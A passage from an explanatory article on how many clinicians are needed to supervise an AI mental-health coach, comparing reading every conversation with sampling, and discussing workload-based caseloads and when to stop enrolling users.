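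The easiest remedy is to undo the change to the detector, if that caused the extra alerts. The duty team needs to see the current wait so that they notice the problem, and they need the authority to call in help or have the change reversed.

### Reading every conversation

A service could avoid relying on a detector by having clinicians read every conversation. At five minutes each, reading 1,160 conversations a day would take about 97 hours daily, or 677 hours a week. The service would need 23 supervisors for the reading alone, and more staff time to review users' progress and make calls.

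One supervisor for every 435 users is expensive but not absurd, and still requires far fewer staff than collaborative care. The stronger objection to reading everything is that the time would do more good if spent phoning users. Reading everything takes about 650 more hours a week than reading a sample of 300. That is enough time for nearly 2,000 calls of 20 minutes, or one to each user about every five weeks. A call might reveal that someone has stopped eating or lost their job, which they may never have mentioned to the coach.

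Supervisors could also miss errors because they would see them so rarely. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a serious error, a supervisor who read for 30 hours a week would see one about every three weeks. Unless supervisors were on shift at all hours, many crises would be hours old before anyone saw them.

For a new service, though, reading every conversation can make sense. With 300 users and 35 conversations a day, it takes about three hours a day, and the clinicians learn how people use the coach. A company can also do it for a few days after a major update, or permanently for a small group of high-risk users.

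### Counting work instead of people

Even if supervisors average 1,000 users each, some may need fewer users than others. In a study of 4,104 remotely monitored hospital patients in *Alarms Research*, patients set off an average of about 70 alarms each, but half set off 28 or fewer, so a minority of patients accounted for most of the alarms. If alerts about an AI coach are spread as unevenly across users, one supervisor could have twice as much work as a colleague with the same number of users.

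Collaborative care already sets a lower caseload for complex patients. It also moves people who have recovered to a relapse prevention plan with less frequent contact. According to the AIMS Center's tracker guide, they can be expected to make up 10% to 20% of a caseload. An AI service could divide users between supervisors by expected minutes of work, based on each user's recent alerts, scores and time since joining. One supervisor might then have 300 users who have just started or are getting worse, while another has 2,000 who have been stable for months.

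The service also needs a point at which it stops accepting new users. The tracker guide suggests that clinics consider limiting enrolment when their care managers' caseloads are full, which is easy to notice because the care managers have no free appointments. An AI coach never runs out of appointments, so a company could double its users in a month without turning anyone away. In the worked example, the service would reach 50 alerts a day at about 15,000 users. It should have a second clinician on duty before then, or close sign-ups until it does.
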